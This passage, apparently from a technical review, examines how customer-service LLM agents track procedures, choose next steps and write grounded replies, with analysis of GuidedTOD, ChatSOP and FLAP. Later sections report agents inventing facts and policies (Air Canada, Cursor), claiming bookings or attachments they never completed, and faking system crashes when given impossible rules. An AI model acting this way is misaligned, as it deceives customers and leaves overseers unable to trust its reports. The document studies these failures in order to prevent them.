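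*WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses system records instead of the agent's words to work out the current step. It takes the last successful call to a company system, finds the most similar step in a workflow learned from past conversations, and suggests the step after it. It also uses the systems' responses and error messages when learning these workflows. In one test, agents completed 93.5% of tasks with workflows learned from full records and 89.6% with workflows learned from records without those responses.

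For Sanders, this method would correctly find that the agent had completed the lookup. Used alone, it would then suggest asking for his membership level, which he has just given. Zhou and colleagues also warn that it can misjudge the stage when a procedure has many branches or repeats the same action. In Sanders's case, the tracker needs the lookup's result as well as confirmation that it succeeded, and it still has to read the conversation to determine that he is a guest.

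## Choosing the next step

An agent that has correctly tracked the conversation must still choose its next step. The factor $p(n \mid \ell, H, G, D)$ in the earlier formula represents this choice. A language model can choose any step, including one the procedure forbids. Researchers have tried to prevent this by re-ranking the model's suggestions, by searching through possible continuations of the conversation, and by steering the model's output as it writes. The main experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so the methods matter more now than the exact scores.

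### Re-ranking with a record of past actions

*Guideline Compliance in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes GuidedTOD, which combines a small language model with a table showing which actions tend to follow each action. Wen and colleagues trained the language model, T5-small (60 million parameters), on about 8,000 ABCD conversations to predict the next action and its values, such as the customer's name. At each point, the model proposes four candidates, each with a probability.

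The table is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Here the states are actions, plus a start and an end. The program takes the actions from the guidelines, then counts how often each action $s'$ followed each action $s$ in past conversations. Dividing by the total gives the transition probability:

$$P(s \to s') = \frac{C(s,s')}{\sum_{u} C(s,u)}$$

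In the published algorithm, the guidelines determine only which actions are in the chain. The transition probabilities come entirely from what human agents did, so a legitimate transition that no agent made has a probability of zero.

Each candidate $c$ then gets a score that combines the two sources, where $X_t$ is the conversation so far and $a_t$ is the last action:

$$\text{score}(c) = \alpha \log P_{\text{model}}(c \mid X_t) + (1-\alpha)\log P(a_t \to c)$$

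The weight $\alpha$ was 0.9 in the main experiments. To see the effect, suppose that Albert Sanders's agent has just queried the system about the mystery fee, and that three of the candidates have these made-up probabilities:

| Candidate | Model | Transition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a refund | 0.50 | 0 | −∞ |
| Update the order | 0.26 | 0.10 | −1.44 |
| Note the membership level | 0.24 | 0.60 | −1.34 |

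The model gives a refund a much higher probability than the other steps, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a refund is ruled out however high that probability is. Of the remaining steps, noting the membership level scores slightly higher than updating the order.

The step favored by the chain wins only because the model rated the two steps almost equally. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by $P_{\text{model}} \times P_{\text{transition}}^{1/9}$, so a sixfold higher transition probability counts only as much as a 1.22-fold higher model probability. The chain therefore mostly decides between steps with similar model probabilities, although a transition probability of zero rules a step out.

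The treatment of zeros can therefore change which step is chosen. A common alternative is smoothing, which gives unseen transitions a small probability. If the refund's transition probability were 0.001 instead of zero, its score would be −1.31, the highest of the candidates. Wen and colleagues don't describe any smoothing, and their diagram marks one rejected candidate "N/A".

The results also suggest that most of the improvement from the chain comes from the veto. With $\alpha = 0.98$, a tenfold difference between transition probabilities counts as a factor of only 1.05, but the system still got every action and value right in 56.1% of conversations, compared with 34.4% without the chain and 61.9% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

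### What the ABCD scores measure

The strongest earlier method in the comparison was DSP, in which a small model predicts the next action and passes it to a larger model as a hint for the reply. The first column below gives the percentage of conversations in which every action and value was right. The second gives the percentage in which the replies also mentioned all the required details.

| System | All actions and values right | Successful conversations |
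|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| DSP | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| GuidedTOD without the chain | 34.4 | 28.7 |
| GuidedTOD | 61.9 | 53.7 |

The chain also reduced the need for training data. Trained on a tenth of the conversations, GuidedTOD got 36.2% completely right, slightly more than DSP trained on all of them. The chain helped less on MultiWOZ, the collection of tourist-information conversations, where it raised the score from 51.1% to 57.9%.

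GPT-4 received no guidelines, so its 4.8% doesn't show that it was bad at following procedures. Its prompt listed the 30 actions and gave five examples, but the opening instructions described an assistant that helps with check-in and gives information such as temperature, which has little to do with an online shop. The conversations ran together without speaker labels. GPT-4 also had to copy the dataset's odd notation. In one example, the account ID appears twice, the second time in place of the order ID.

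The scoring was also strict, because one mistake made the whole conversation count as wrong. With four or five actions per conversation, an agent that got each one right half the time would score 3% to 6%, assuming independent errors. T5-small had thousands of conversations to learn the shop's habits and notation from. The comparison shows that five examples are a poor substitute for that training, but it gives little evidence of how GPT-4 would have done with the guidelines.

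Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy on single actions. The language model alone got 71.1% right, and the chain alone got 76.8% right without using the text of the conversation. Together they reached 84.8%. This was close to the limit for choosing between them, which was about 88%, the share of cases in which at least one was right.

The chain may have done so well partly because it supplied information the models lacked, rather than because it enforced a rule. It always receives the last action, whereas the published examples of the models' input leave out completed actions. Adding those actions to the input would be a simple way to check.

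"Compliance" is also a loose description of these scores, which measure agreement with what human agents did. The agent's actions exactly matched a sequence in the guidelines in only 67 of the 1,004 test conversations. Some of the mismatch is probably due to naming, since one guideline has "Jacket" where the conversation has "Search Jacket". The guidelines' branches would explain more of it.

### Why the last action isn't enough

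The chain's states contain the names of actions but not their values, such as a membership level of "silver". Once the agent has noted a level, the chain gives a refund the same probability for every customer. That probability is an average over past customers:

$$P(\text{refund} \mid \text{level noted}) = \sum_{m} P(m)\,P(\text{refund} \mid m)$$

If 60% of them were Gold or Silver and all of those got refunds, the chain would set the probability of a refund at 0.6, even for a guest.

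One published conversation shows this kind of failure. Sanders, this time a silver member, complains that the shop charged him twice for a subscription. After noting his level, GuidedTOD predicted a $20 refund. The correct action was to query the system, which found no error, and the agent then told him that a silver member couldn't get a refund without one. The language model got this wrong even with the word "silver" in its input, so the chain wasn't the only problem, but the chain had no way to correct the mistake.

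Developers could split the state into "level noted: silver", "level noted: guest" and so on. But with four levels and two possible lookup results, one state would become eight, and each would appear in fewer past conversations. More of the legitimate transitions would then have a count of zero, and the veto would wrongly exclude them.

The chain also covers only actions in company systems, so it leaves out steps in which the agent only tells the customer something. For example, once the agent has noted that Sanders is a guest, the next step in the mystery-fee procedure is to tell him that the fee stays.

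### Predicting the procedure as a graph

*ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph that contains the customer's states as well as the agent's actions. In its main example, a bank's agent calls a customer to activate a credit card. After the agent verifies the customer's identity, the graph splits into "cardholder" and "non-cardholder" branches, and the agent says goodbye to a non-cardholder. Such branches handle conditions that depend on the customer's latest answer, but conditions that depend on an earlier answer still need separate paths, as in the STAR flowcharts.

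A language model draws the graph before the conversation starts. It receives a description of the task and the names of all the boxes, then predicts the arrows between them. Li and colleagues compared the predicted graphs with graphs that people had checked, counting a path as correct only if it matched exactly.

When prompted for the graph directly, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 71.9 and Qwen1.5-72B scored 37.7. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score to 77.0, the best result, but one in five of its predicted paths was still wrong.

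A company that has already written its procedure would do better to supply its own graph than to have a model generate one. A model might infer that a bank should verify a customer's identity before discussing a card, but it couldn't infer that a shop waives a fee for silver members and not for bronze ones. Li and colleagues found that more accurate graphs generally led to more accurate conversations, although improving a very poor graph made little difference.

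### Searching ahead

During the conversation, ChatSOP uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. ChatSOP builds a tree of possible continuations, in which each point $d$ is a state of the conversation and each branch is an action $a$. It repeats four operations to build this tree.

**Selection.** Starting from the present, the program moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest value of

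$$Q(d,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(d)}{N(c(d,a))}}$$

Here $Q$ is an estimate of how good the action is, $N$ is the number of visits, $c(d,a)$ is the point the action leads to, and $w$ is 1. The second term favours actions the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a point three times, choosing action A twice and action B once, with $Q$ values of 1.0 and 0.8. A scores 1.0 + 0.74 = 1.74 and B scores 0.8 + 1.05 = 1.85, so the program tries B next, although A has the higher $Q$ value.

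In the expansion step, when the program reaches an unexplored point, it prompts the language model for three possible actions. The prompt lists all the actions, with an instruction to prioritise those that come next in the graph.

In the simulation step, the language model writes what the agent would say and predicts the customer's next state. The program continues with the best-rated action until the conversation ends or the path reaches the eight-level limit.

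During **back-propagation**, the program uses the ratings along the path to update $Q$ for each action on it. A poor result later therefore lowers the value of the actions that led to it.

After three rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$. With so few rounds, the bonus for rarely tried actions has little chance to affect the result.

The value $Q$ is supposed to balance two things:

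$$Q(d,a) = \lambda\,\bigl(L(d,a) + (1-\lambda)\,T(d,a)\bigr)$$

$L$ is the average of several yes-or-no judgements by a language model about whether the action makes sense. $T$ is a reward for finishing the task, with 0.7 for success, 0.3 for any other ending and 0 otherwise. As written, the published paper sets $\lambda$ to 1, so $1-\lambda$ is zero, $Q = L$ and $T$ has no effect.

Success still counts indirectly, because $L$ is based on a prompt about whether the action conforms to the procedure or helps to guide the user towards success. This is a problem for compliance, because an agent that skipped a required warning to get a card activated sooner could pass on the second criterion alone.

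### Accuracy and cost of the search

Li and colleagues tested the search on Chinese conversations that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected. They compared it with two prompts, one without the procedure and one that named the actions the procedure recommends next. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the agent chose the right action.

| Model | No procedure | Recommended actions in prompt | Search |
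|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 82.1 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.4 | 52.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 68.6 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 76.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 27.95 points is GPT-3.5's improvement over the prompt without a procedure. About half of that gain came from naming the recommended actions. For GPT-4o, naming them added 12.5 points and the search added another 4.3. Llama 3, by contrast, did worse with the recommendations in its prompt but much better with the search.

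The search helped less with whole conversations. GPT-4o got every turn right in 46.3% of them, up from 43.4% with the recommended actions alone, while Qwen's figure fell from 30.7% to 29.3%.

In human evaluations of Llama 3, the search raised the share of conversations that reached their goal without errors from 22% to 41%. But each turn took 19.5 seconds instead of 2.6 and cost $0.456 instead of $0.055. At the dataset's average of 7.67 turns, a conversation would cost about $3.50 instead of $0.42. Phone callers would also find a 20-second pause before every reply hard to accept.

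### Steering the model as it writes

Constrained decoding restricts the output as the model generates it. In the standard form, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, a program checks before each token which continuations would break a rule and sets their probabilities to zero. This works well for rules about form, such as allowing only the names of real actions. It is harder to apply to a procedure, because the first few words of a sentence often don't show which step the model is about to take.

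The system in *FLAP* (Roy, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) looks ahead by writing a complete plan for a single request, such as booking a flight. Each entry in the plan has a short "thought" and a call to a company system. One graph records the order of the procedure's steps, and another records which calls need results from other calls. For example, `FindFlight` needs the airport codes that `GetAirports` returns. A step or call is permitted once everything it depends on is in the plan.

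For each of ten possible next tokens, the program lets the model write ahead by up to 32 tokens, then scores the thought and call that result. The score $H$ is the sum of four parts:

- The thought's similarity to the nearest step in the procedures, multiplied by 1 for continuing the same step, 0.5 for moving on within the procedure, 0.1 for switching to another procedure, or 0 if the step isn't permitted.
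- A value for the call: 1 if it is permitted, about 0.1 if it is out of order or doesn't exist, and 0 if the plan already contains it.
- The thought's similarity to the customer's request.
- The thought's similarity to the description of the call.

If the output breaks the required format, $H$ is zero. The program then combines $H$ with the model's own probability $P$ for the token:

$$S = 0.3\,P + 0.7\,H$$

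Suppose the plan already contains `GetAirports`, and every similarity is 0.8. Finding a flight scores $H = 0.4 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.0$, while ordering the trip immediately scores $0 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.7$. After weighting, the gap is 0.91. Since $P$ can't exceed 1, the model's preference can add at most 0.3, which is too little to close the gap. Roy and colleagues describe the low value for a forbidden call as a soft constraint, but here it has the same effect as a ban.

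The tests of FLAP used 260 requests across four domains. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the best of four versions of FLAP cut the share of calls that broke a dependency from 40.3% to 3.6%. The version with all four parts of the score cut it to 7.7%.

The improvement came largely from Mistral making calls it had been skipping. Without FLAP, it searched for flights before getting the airport codes, and its plans averaged 4.8 calls when they needed 6.8. But the share of procedure steps in the wrong order rose from 3.1% to 6.5% in the best version. Each plan from that version also still needed about two calls added or removed, so respecting the dependencies didn't guarantee a correct plan.

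FLAP was slow, and it needs the model's token scores, which companies that sell access to closed models may not provide. Forcing the output to follow rules can also distort it. *AdapTrack* (2025), a study of code generation, found that standard constrained decoding can produce output that obeys the rules but distorts what the model would otherwise have written. Its method backtracks and tries another route when too many of the next options are invalid. Similarly, a customer service model prevented from offering a refund might choose a permitted but pointless action when it should explain why there is no refund.

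### When the customer has a good reason to change course

If Sanders corrects his order ID after the agent has looked up the fee, the agent has to go back to the lookup and perhaps the identity check. These methods handle that correction very differently.

GuidedTOD would allow the agent to return to the identity check only if some past agent had done so directly after a lookup. In most of ABCD's scenarios, 97% or more of the transitions in the test conversations also appeared in the training data, but for questions about single items the figure was 89%. Strictly vetoing unseen transitions would therefore exclude some moves that human agents made.

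FLAP would have more trouble repeating the lookup, because a call already in the plan gets zero for that part of the score, less than the 0.1 for a call that doesn't exist. Someone would first have to remove the earlier lookup from the program's list of completed calls. Roy and colleagues assume that customers don't change their minds and leave such cases to future work.

ChatSOP could repeat either step, because every action stays available throughout the search. But it can also depart from the procedure for the company's benefit. In one example, a customer invited to a golf event says they will think about it. The procedure has no step for further persuasion, and the agent given only the recommended actions stopped trying to persuade the customer, while the agent with the search continued. Li and colleagues count the continued persuasion as a success, but a company that tells its agents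 to accept a hesitant answer would count it as a violation.

A bigger change would be for Sanders to say he never placed the order, because the agent would then need a different procedure. GuidedTOD has a separate chain for each broad scenario, so it would first have to detect that the scenario had changed. FLAP allows a switch at a reduced weight, but it would keep comparing each thought with his original question about the fee. ChatSOP's graph covers a single task, although its list of actions includes an "other actions" option.

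Sanders might also ask the agent to depart from the procedure for a bad reason, such as by simply insisting that it remove the fee. Rules about facts can distinguish this from a corrected order ID, but rules about the order of actions can't, because both call for something other than the expected next step. If the procedure requires a lookup for the current order ID, a new ID makes the old lookup invalid, and repeating it becomes the correct next step. If removing the fee requires a Gold or Silver membership, insisting doesn't meet that requirement.

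## Writing a short reply without inventing details

After choosing the next step, the agent has to put it into words, which the last factor in the formula represents, $p(r \mid n, \ell, H, G, D)$. TOD-ProcBench covers this in its reply-writing task, although the prompt takes the model through all three operations. The model reads the conversation and the procedure, lists the steps the agent has already taken, and picks the next one. It then writes a reply of fewer than three sentences that carries out this step and adds no details from outside it. The reasoning and the reply go inside separate pairs of tags so a program can extract the reply.

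Ghazarian and colleagues ran this prompt on 3,310 partial conversations, after filtering out turns in which the human agent only greeted the customer or expressed sympathy. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't see what the human agent had written. The English scores, repeated from the earlier comparison of formats, are 93% to 95% for the three Claude models and far lower for some of the smaller models. Those low scores look odd next to the scores in other languages. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed for each conversation language, with the procedure always in English.

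| Model | English | French | German | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 31 | 31 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 48 | 58 | 36 | 52 | 39 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 24 |

Gemma scores almost 60 points lower outside English, while Llama scores four times as high in German as in English. Neither model shows a similar change elsewhere in TOD-ProcBench. In recognising replies that broke a procedure, Gemma's accuracy was 70% in English and 69% in French, and Llama's was 73% in both English and German. Llama was also slightly worse in German than in English at picking the document and action.

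A more likely cause, already mentioned for the low English scores, is that some smaller models ignored the required output format. If a share $f$ of a model's replies has the right format, and a share $c$ of those complies, the score is roughly $f \times c$. Llama's 14% in English could mean that few of its replies had the right format and nearly all of those complied, or that nearly all had the right format but few complied. Ghazarian and colleagues don't report $f$, so the low scores are poor evidence of how well these models word a reply. A company could also fix this fault easily, since constrained decoding works well for rules about form.

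### Why 95% here and 39% before

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95% on the reply task but only 39% on picking the document and next action. Part of the gap arises because the reply task supplies the right document. But even with the right document, the model chose the right action only 48% of the time, so a 47-point gap remains unexplained.

One possible explanation is that several next steps are often acceptable. In the procedure for changing a phone number, the agent verifies the customer's identity by asking for two or three of six items, such as a zip code, a PIN or an email address. Asking for any of the 35 possible combinations follows the procedure. In the earlier task, by contrast, only one action counts as correct, even when the conditions for several overlap. A reply like "Thanks, let me check that for you" would fit "validate purchase", "verify identity" and "enter details" equally well.

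Long replies may also have raised the models' scores. Ghazarian and colleagues noticed that models usually wrote longer turns than necessary because they had trouble isolating one next action. In one example, a gold member wants to return a jacket that is the wrong size, and the human agent in the data asks only for an address for the shipping label. A model might use the same reply to approve the return, ask for the address and ask how the customer wants to send the jacket back. If the judge accepts any reply that contains the right step, covering more steps raises the score. No figures have been published on the length of the replies or the number of steps in them, so it's hard to tell how much this affected the scores.

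The third possibility is that the judge is lenient. For a true compliance rate of 48% to show up as 95%, the judge would have to pass about 91% of the violations, even if it passed every compliant reply:

$$0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.91 \approx 0.95$$

The judge was 76% accurate on a balanced set with planted violations, so it passed at most 48% of the violations. Ordinary leniency is therefore too small to close the gap. The judge could still be far more lenient towards replies with natural mistakes, particularly its own, because a model that misreads the current step when writing a reply may well misread it the same way when judging. But Gemma, which comes from a different company, also scored 90% in English.

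The first explanation probably accounts for most of the difference, because the earlier task's labels are so strict. The 95% is probably still somewhat too high. Ghazarian and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts, and a simple way to test this would be to have people reread a few hundred of the replies.

### Keeping the reply short

Long replies cause problems even when they contain the right step. A customer who gets three questions at once may answer only one, which makes it harder to track where the agent is in the procedure. A reply that skips ahead can also commit the company too early, for example by promising a shipping label before the agent has checked whether the return qualifies. Each added statement also increases the chance of an error. If each statement had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a reply with one statement would contain an error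 2% of the time, and a reply with five would contain at least one about 10% of the time.

The usual way to keep replies short is to set a limit in the prompt, but models don't reliably keep to it. In *TEA-Bench*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that offer emotional support and can look things up, such as the weather or nearby parks. They told the agents to use fewer than 30 words per message, but the agents' messages averaged about 38 words in the 365 conversations later selected for quality. A program can count the words and send an overlong reply back for rewriting. Cutting the reply off at a fixed length is riskier, since it may remove the question the customer needs to answer.

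The procedure also affects the length of replies. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, advises companies to put one action in each step, so that verifying an identity, checking a balance and processing a payment become three steps. An agent that carries out one step at a time then has less to say in each reply.

Shortening a reply can go wrong if it removes a question that the procedure depends on. Zendesk recommends the order Tell, Ask, Conditional: the agent tells the customer something, asks a question, and only then evaluates a condition. Suppose a company writes these two steps for Albert Sanders, the guest with the mystery fee:

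1. Tell the customer that the fee has to stay.
2. If the customer asks how to upgrade their membership, explain the levels.

The author meant the second step to apply to Sanders's next message, but the agent has no instruction to wait for it. The agent checks the condition immediately, finds no question about upgrades, and, on Zendesk's platform, repeats its last message, so Sanders is told twice in a row that the fee has to stay. Adding "Did that answer your question?" between the two steps makes the agent wait for his answer and check the condition against it.

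Zendesk also suggests including sample replies. In one example, a customer complains about a high bill and the agent answers, "I see your charges include extra data usage this month." This reply is short, but it's true only if the customer's account shows extra data usage. An agent that copied it without checking the account would be making up the result of a lookup.

### What agents make up

Ghazarian and colleagues give examples of several kinds of invented detail. They altered a procedure, then had a language model rewrite a human agent's reply to fit the altered version. The examples are therefore useful for showing what inventions look like, but not for estimating how often agents produce them.

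The simplest kind of error is a wrong number. One procedure allows up to 7 days for an order to arrive, counted from the day the customer placed it. The altered reply gives 11 business days after shipping, which is at least 15 calendar days and is counted from a later date. In another example, the procedure calls for a new shipment after 7 days, but the agent tells a customer who has waited 5 days that the company normally waits three weeks before acting. Both replies sound routine, and a customer who believed either one would wait too long before complaining.

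Agents can also make up what a system contains. In one conversation, Sanders asks when his annual subscription fee is due. The agent has pulled up his account but hasn't verified his identity or checked the subscription. In the altered reply, the agent claims that company records show a $50 fee due on March 1, then offers to check the records. If those details had been real, the agent would have disclosed them before verifying his identity.

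An agent that runs the lookup can still misreport the result. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate type of error in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. The agent plans correctly and calls the right tool, but then distorts or leaves out part of the result. This is harder to spot than a missing lookup because the record shows the agent taking every required step.

Some of the most serious invented details are about actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that was booking flights for a user. The agent twice described a web page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. It then added two flights to the user's real Google Calendar as "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete, although it had never verified the confirmation. In another run, an agent sent an email saying that a handbook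 was attached, but there was no attachment.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often agents report results from tools they never ran. The study tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail systems. The measured rate, which is a lower bound, ranged from 0 to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. The main cause was that the program running the model let it write a lookup request and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the lookup.

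Companies can fix the program so that it stops the model as soon as the model requests a lookup, runs the lookup, and lets the model continue only when the result is in the conversation. The 42.5% shouldn't be taken as a property of the model alone, and an agent on a better-designed platform would probably do this less often.

Finally, a model can invent a rule or a promise. In another altered reply, the agent tells a gold member that the shop doesn't allow gold members unlimited returns, although the actual rule allows them. A model can also promise something it has no power to grant. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a discussion of the legal questions, describes a customer who bargained a chatbot up to an 80% discount and got a coupon code from it. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the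 deposit and cancelled the order.

### Air Canada and Cursor

The best-documented case of a false rule reaching a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced fare for bereaved relatives. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page about bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip.

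Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also rejected the argument about the link, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the ticket price and the reduced fare. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02.

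The Air Canada ruling doesn't establish that a language model invented a policy, though people often cite it as an example of that. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been sending a fixed message that someone had written incorrectly or failed to update. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, since the tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

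In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the startup Anysphere, noticed that switching between devices logged them out (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that the logouts were expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. No such policy existed. The story spread quickly among programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. One of the company's founders then apologised for the incorrect answer and said that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

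The user had asked for a reason, as Sanders did about his fee, and the bot gave one that fit the facts, so the user had little reason to doubt it. Moffatt could have found the correct rule with one click, but a Cursor user would have had to prove that a policy didn't exist.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

One way to catch inventions is to split the reply into individual claims and look for a source for each. Sui and colleagues do this with a second language model, which reads the whole conversation but judges only the agent's last reply. Its prompt sets out these steps:

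1. Decide whether the reply contains any facts or advice that depend on the situation, such as a place, a time or an event. Sympathy and general suggestions don't count.
2. Split that content into the smallest units of information.
3. For each unit, check whether the user stated it earlier or a tool returned it.
4. Allow harmless rewording, such as "a nearby park" for a park that the agent has looked up.
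5. If even one unit has no source, mark the whole reply as containing an invention and describe the most obvious one.

A customer-service version would also need the procedure as a source. Otherwise, it would reject a correct statement like "we can't remove this fee on a guest membership", because neither Sanders nor a lookup supplied that rule. It would also have to check promises and claims about actions. It might produce the following for the altered reply about the subscription fee.

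| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Sanders has a subscription with an annual fee | He mentioned both |
| The fee is $50 | None |
| It is due on March 1 | None |
| These details come from company records | None, as the agent hadn't checked the subscription |
| The agent will check the subscription | The procedure, but only after an identity check |

The reply fails on three claims. The claim in the last row has a source but comes too early, so a reply can pass a grounding check and still break the procedure. For rules, the check also has to compare the rule's conditions with what the agent knows about the customer. The returns procedure gives "six months" only for silver members, so a check that just searched for the figure would let the agent promise six months to a guest.

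Sui and colleagues had people label 150 replies to test their method. The published scores correspond to 51 replies with invented details caught, 16 missed and 6 sound replies wrongly flagged. Suppose a company's agent invented details in 10% of its replies and the method performed equally well there. Out of 1,000 replies, it would catch about 76 of the 100 with invented details and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 900. Nearly half of the flags would then be false, which is tolerable if each one triggers a rewrite but expensive if it sends the customer to a human agent.

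Models are worse at checking longer records. Qiu and colleagues planted subtle errors in records of agents at work, including their plans and tool calls, and asked 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, whether each record contained one. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing in either language. This test is harder than checking one reply because the error could be anywhere in the record, but the results suggest giving the checking model one reply and its possible sources rather than a full record.

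A simple program can do part of the checking more dependably. Gurram's method, which uses no language model for scoring, extracts values such as prices, dates and product names from the answer and checks that each matches the correct lookup, the user's request or a simple calculation from them. If the answer claims that the agent changed something, the system's records must show the change. The program disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 answers. The underlying data supported the program on 16 of them, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a believable result, which most of the annotators accepted. They had seen only a description of the task, without the correct values.

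That method works for scoring because Gurram could calculate the right answer for every simulated task. A live system has only what the agent looked up, which may be the wrong thing. Gurram also replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as another city or another patient's ID, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. If Sanders's agent looked up someone else's order, it could report the result faithfully and a grounding check would find nothing wrong. Gurram's live monitor, a separate set of rules for holding back suspicious answers, reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding more answers, and it did no better than withholding the same number at random.

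### Fixed wording, filled slots and missing facts

Besides checking a reply after the model has written it, the company can leave the model less to write. A Say step, which sends an exact message, prevents accidental changes of wording, but whoever writes the message must get it right and keep it up to date. If Air Canada's chatbot was using fixed text, it failed because that text was wrong or out of date.

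When facts differ between customers, a program can insert them into a sentence template from company records. Sanders's agent might use the template "We added this fee because {reason}" and take the reason directly from the lookup. The model chooses when to send the sentence but never writes the reason. The same method works for limits such as the 7-day wait, which the company could store once and insert wherever a reply mentions it. The wording around the slots needs care. If the system holds only an estimated delivery date, "Your order will arrive on {date}" turns the estimate into a promise, even though the date is correct.

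Access to real information also makes invention less common. In the test by Sui and colleagues, all nine models invented less when they could use tools. The share of factual replies containing an invention fell from 65% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 62% to 58% for Qwen3-Next 80B. A model that has tools may still not use them when it should.

Sometimes the agent can't get the fact it needs and has to say so. *TRACE* (2026) uses CAR-bench, a set of tests in which an in-car assistant sometimes lacks a tool or result it needs. The assistant passes only if it acknowledges the gap instead of making something up. When a task is ambiguous, the assistant should ask the user only if it can't resolve the ambiguity itself. A customer-service agent can do much the same by looking up what the company knows, asking for what only the customer knows, and handing the conversation to a person if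 neither source has the answer.

Agents need to be particularly careful when an action appears to fail, because it may have succeeded despite a timeout or an error message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies this problem. An agent that tries again may refund a customer twice, and one that reports a failure tells the customer something false. The paper proposes checking the system's current state first and retrying only if the action hasn't taken effect. Developers can test for such mistakes in advance with a method like that of *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which compares a system's records before and after the agent's run. If the agent said it had issued a refund but hadn't, the records would be unchanged.

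Zendesk also advises that an agent retry a timed-out system call up to twice and then escalate. An instruction to "try again" sets no limit and provides no fallback, so the agent may invent a fallback. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, gave agents sets of rules that no reply could satisfy all at once. The agents made up believable outside obstacles and presented them as facts. In the most extreme cases, an agent pretended that the whole system had crashed. The agents did not become honest again when given the correct data partway through the conversation.

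The mystery-fee procedure comes close to creating this situation. If the company made no error, the agent must explain the reason for the fee, but the procedure doesn't cover cases where the system gives no reason. It mentions a manager only for Bronze members, so an agent that followed it literally couldn't offer Sanders one. The procedure's author could fix this by adding one line: "If the system shows no reason, say so and pass the case to a person who can find out." The agent could then reply, "I can't see why we added this fee, so I'm asking a colleague to check."

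## Checking whether a reply follows the procedure

A company needs to check its agent's replies when it compares models and after the agent starts talking to customers. The oldest automatic method compares each reply with what a human agent wrote at the same point. Some measures count shared words, while others, such as BERTScore, compare a language model's representations of the words' meanings.

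A reply's similarity to the human agent's reply is a poor guide to whether it follows the procedure. Suppose the human agent wrote "Orders can take up to 7 days to arrive." The table gives the scores of two other replies on the word-overlap measure from the recipe tracker, where identical texts score 1.

| Reply | Word overlap | Complies? |
|---|---|---|
| "Please allow a week for delivery." | 0 | Yes |
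| "Orders can take up to 11 days to arrive." | 0.89 | No |

A measure based on meaning would handle the paraphrase better, but it would probably still rate the reply with the wrong number as almost identical to the original. In tests by Min and colleagues, replies from a model given all the remaining actions were less similar to the human replies than those from a model given no actions (BERTScore 0.16 against 0.19), but they scored higher for compliance (0.60 against 0.50). Min and colleagues measured compliance with a program they had built because no such measure existed.

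### ComplianceScorer

The program, ComplianceScorer (2023), is a version of RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019. It receives a prescribed action and a block of conversation (the stretch between two actions), and returns a number for how well they match. Min and colleagues trained it on pairs of blocks with this loss:

$$l(\theta) = -\sum_{(p,\,b_w,\,b_l)} \log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(p,b_w) - r_\theta(p,b_l)\bigr)$$

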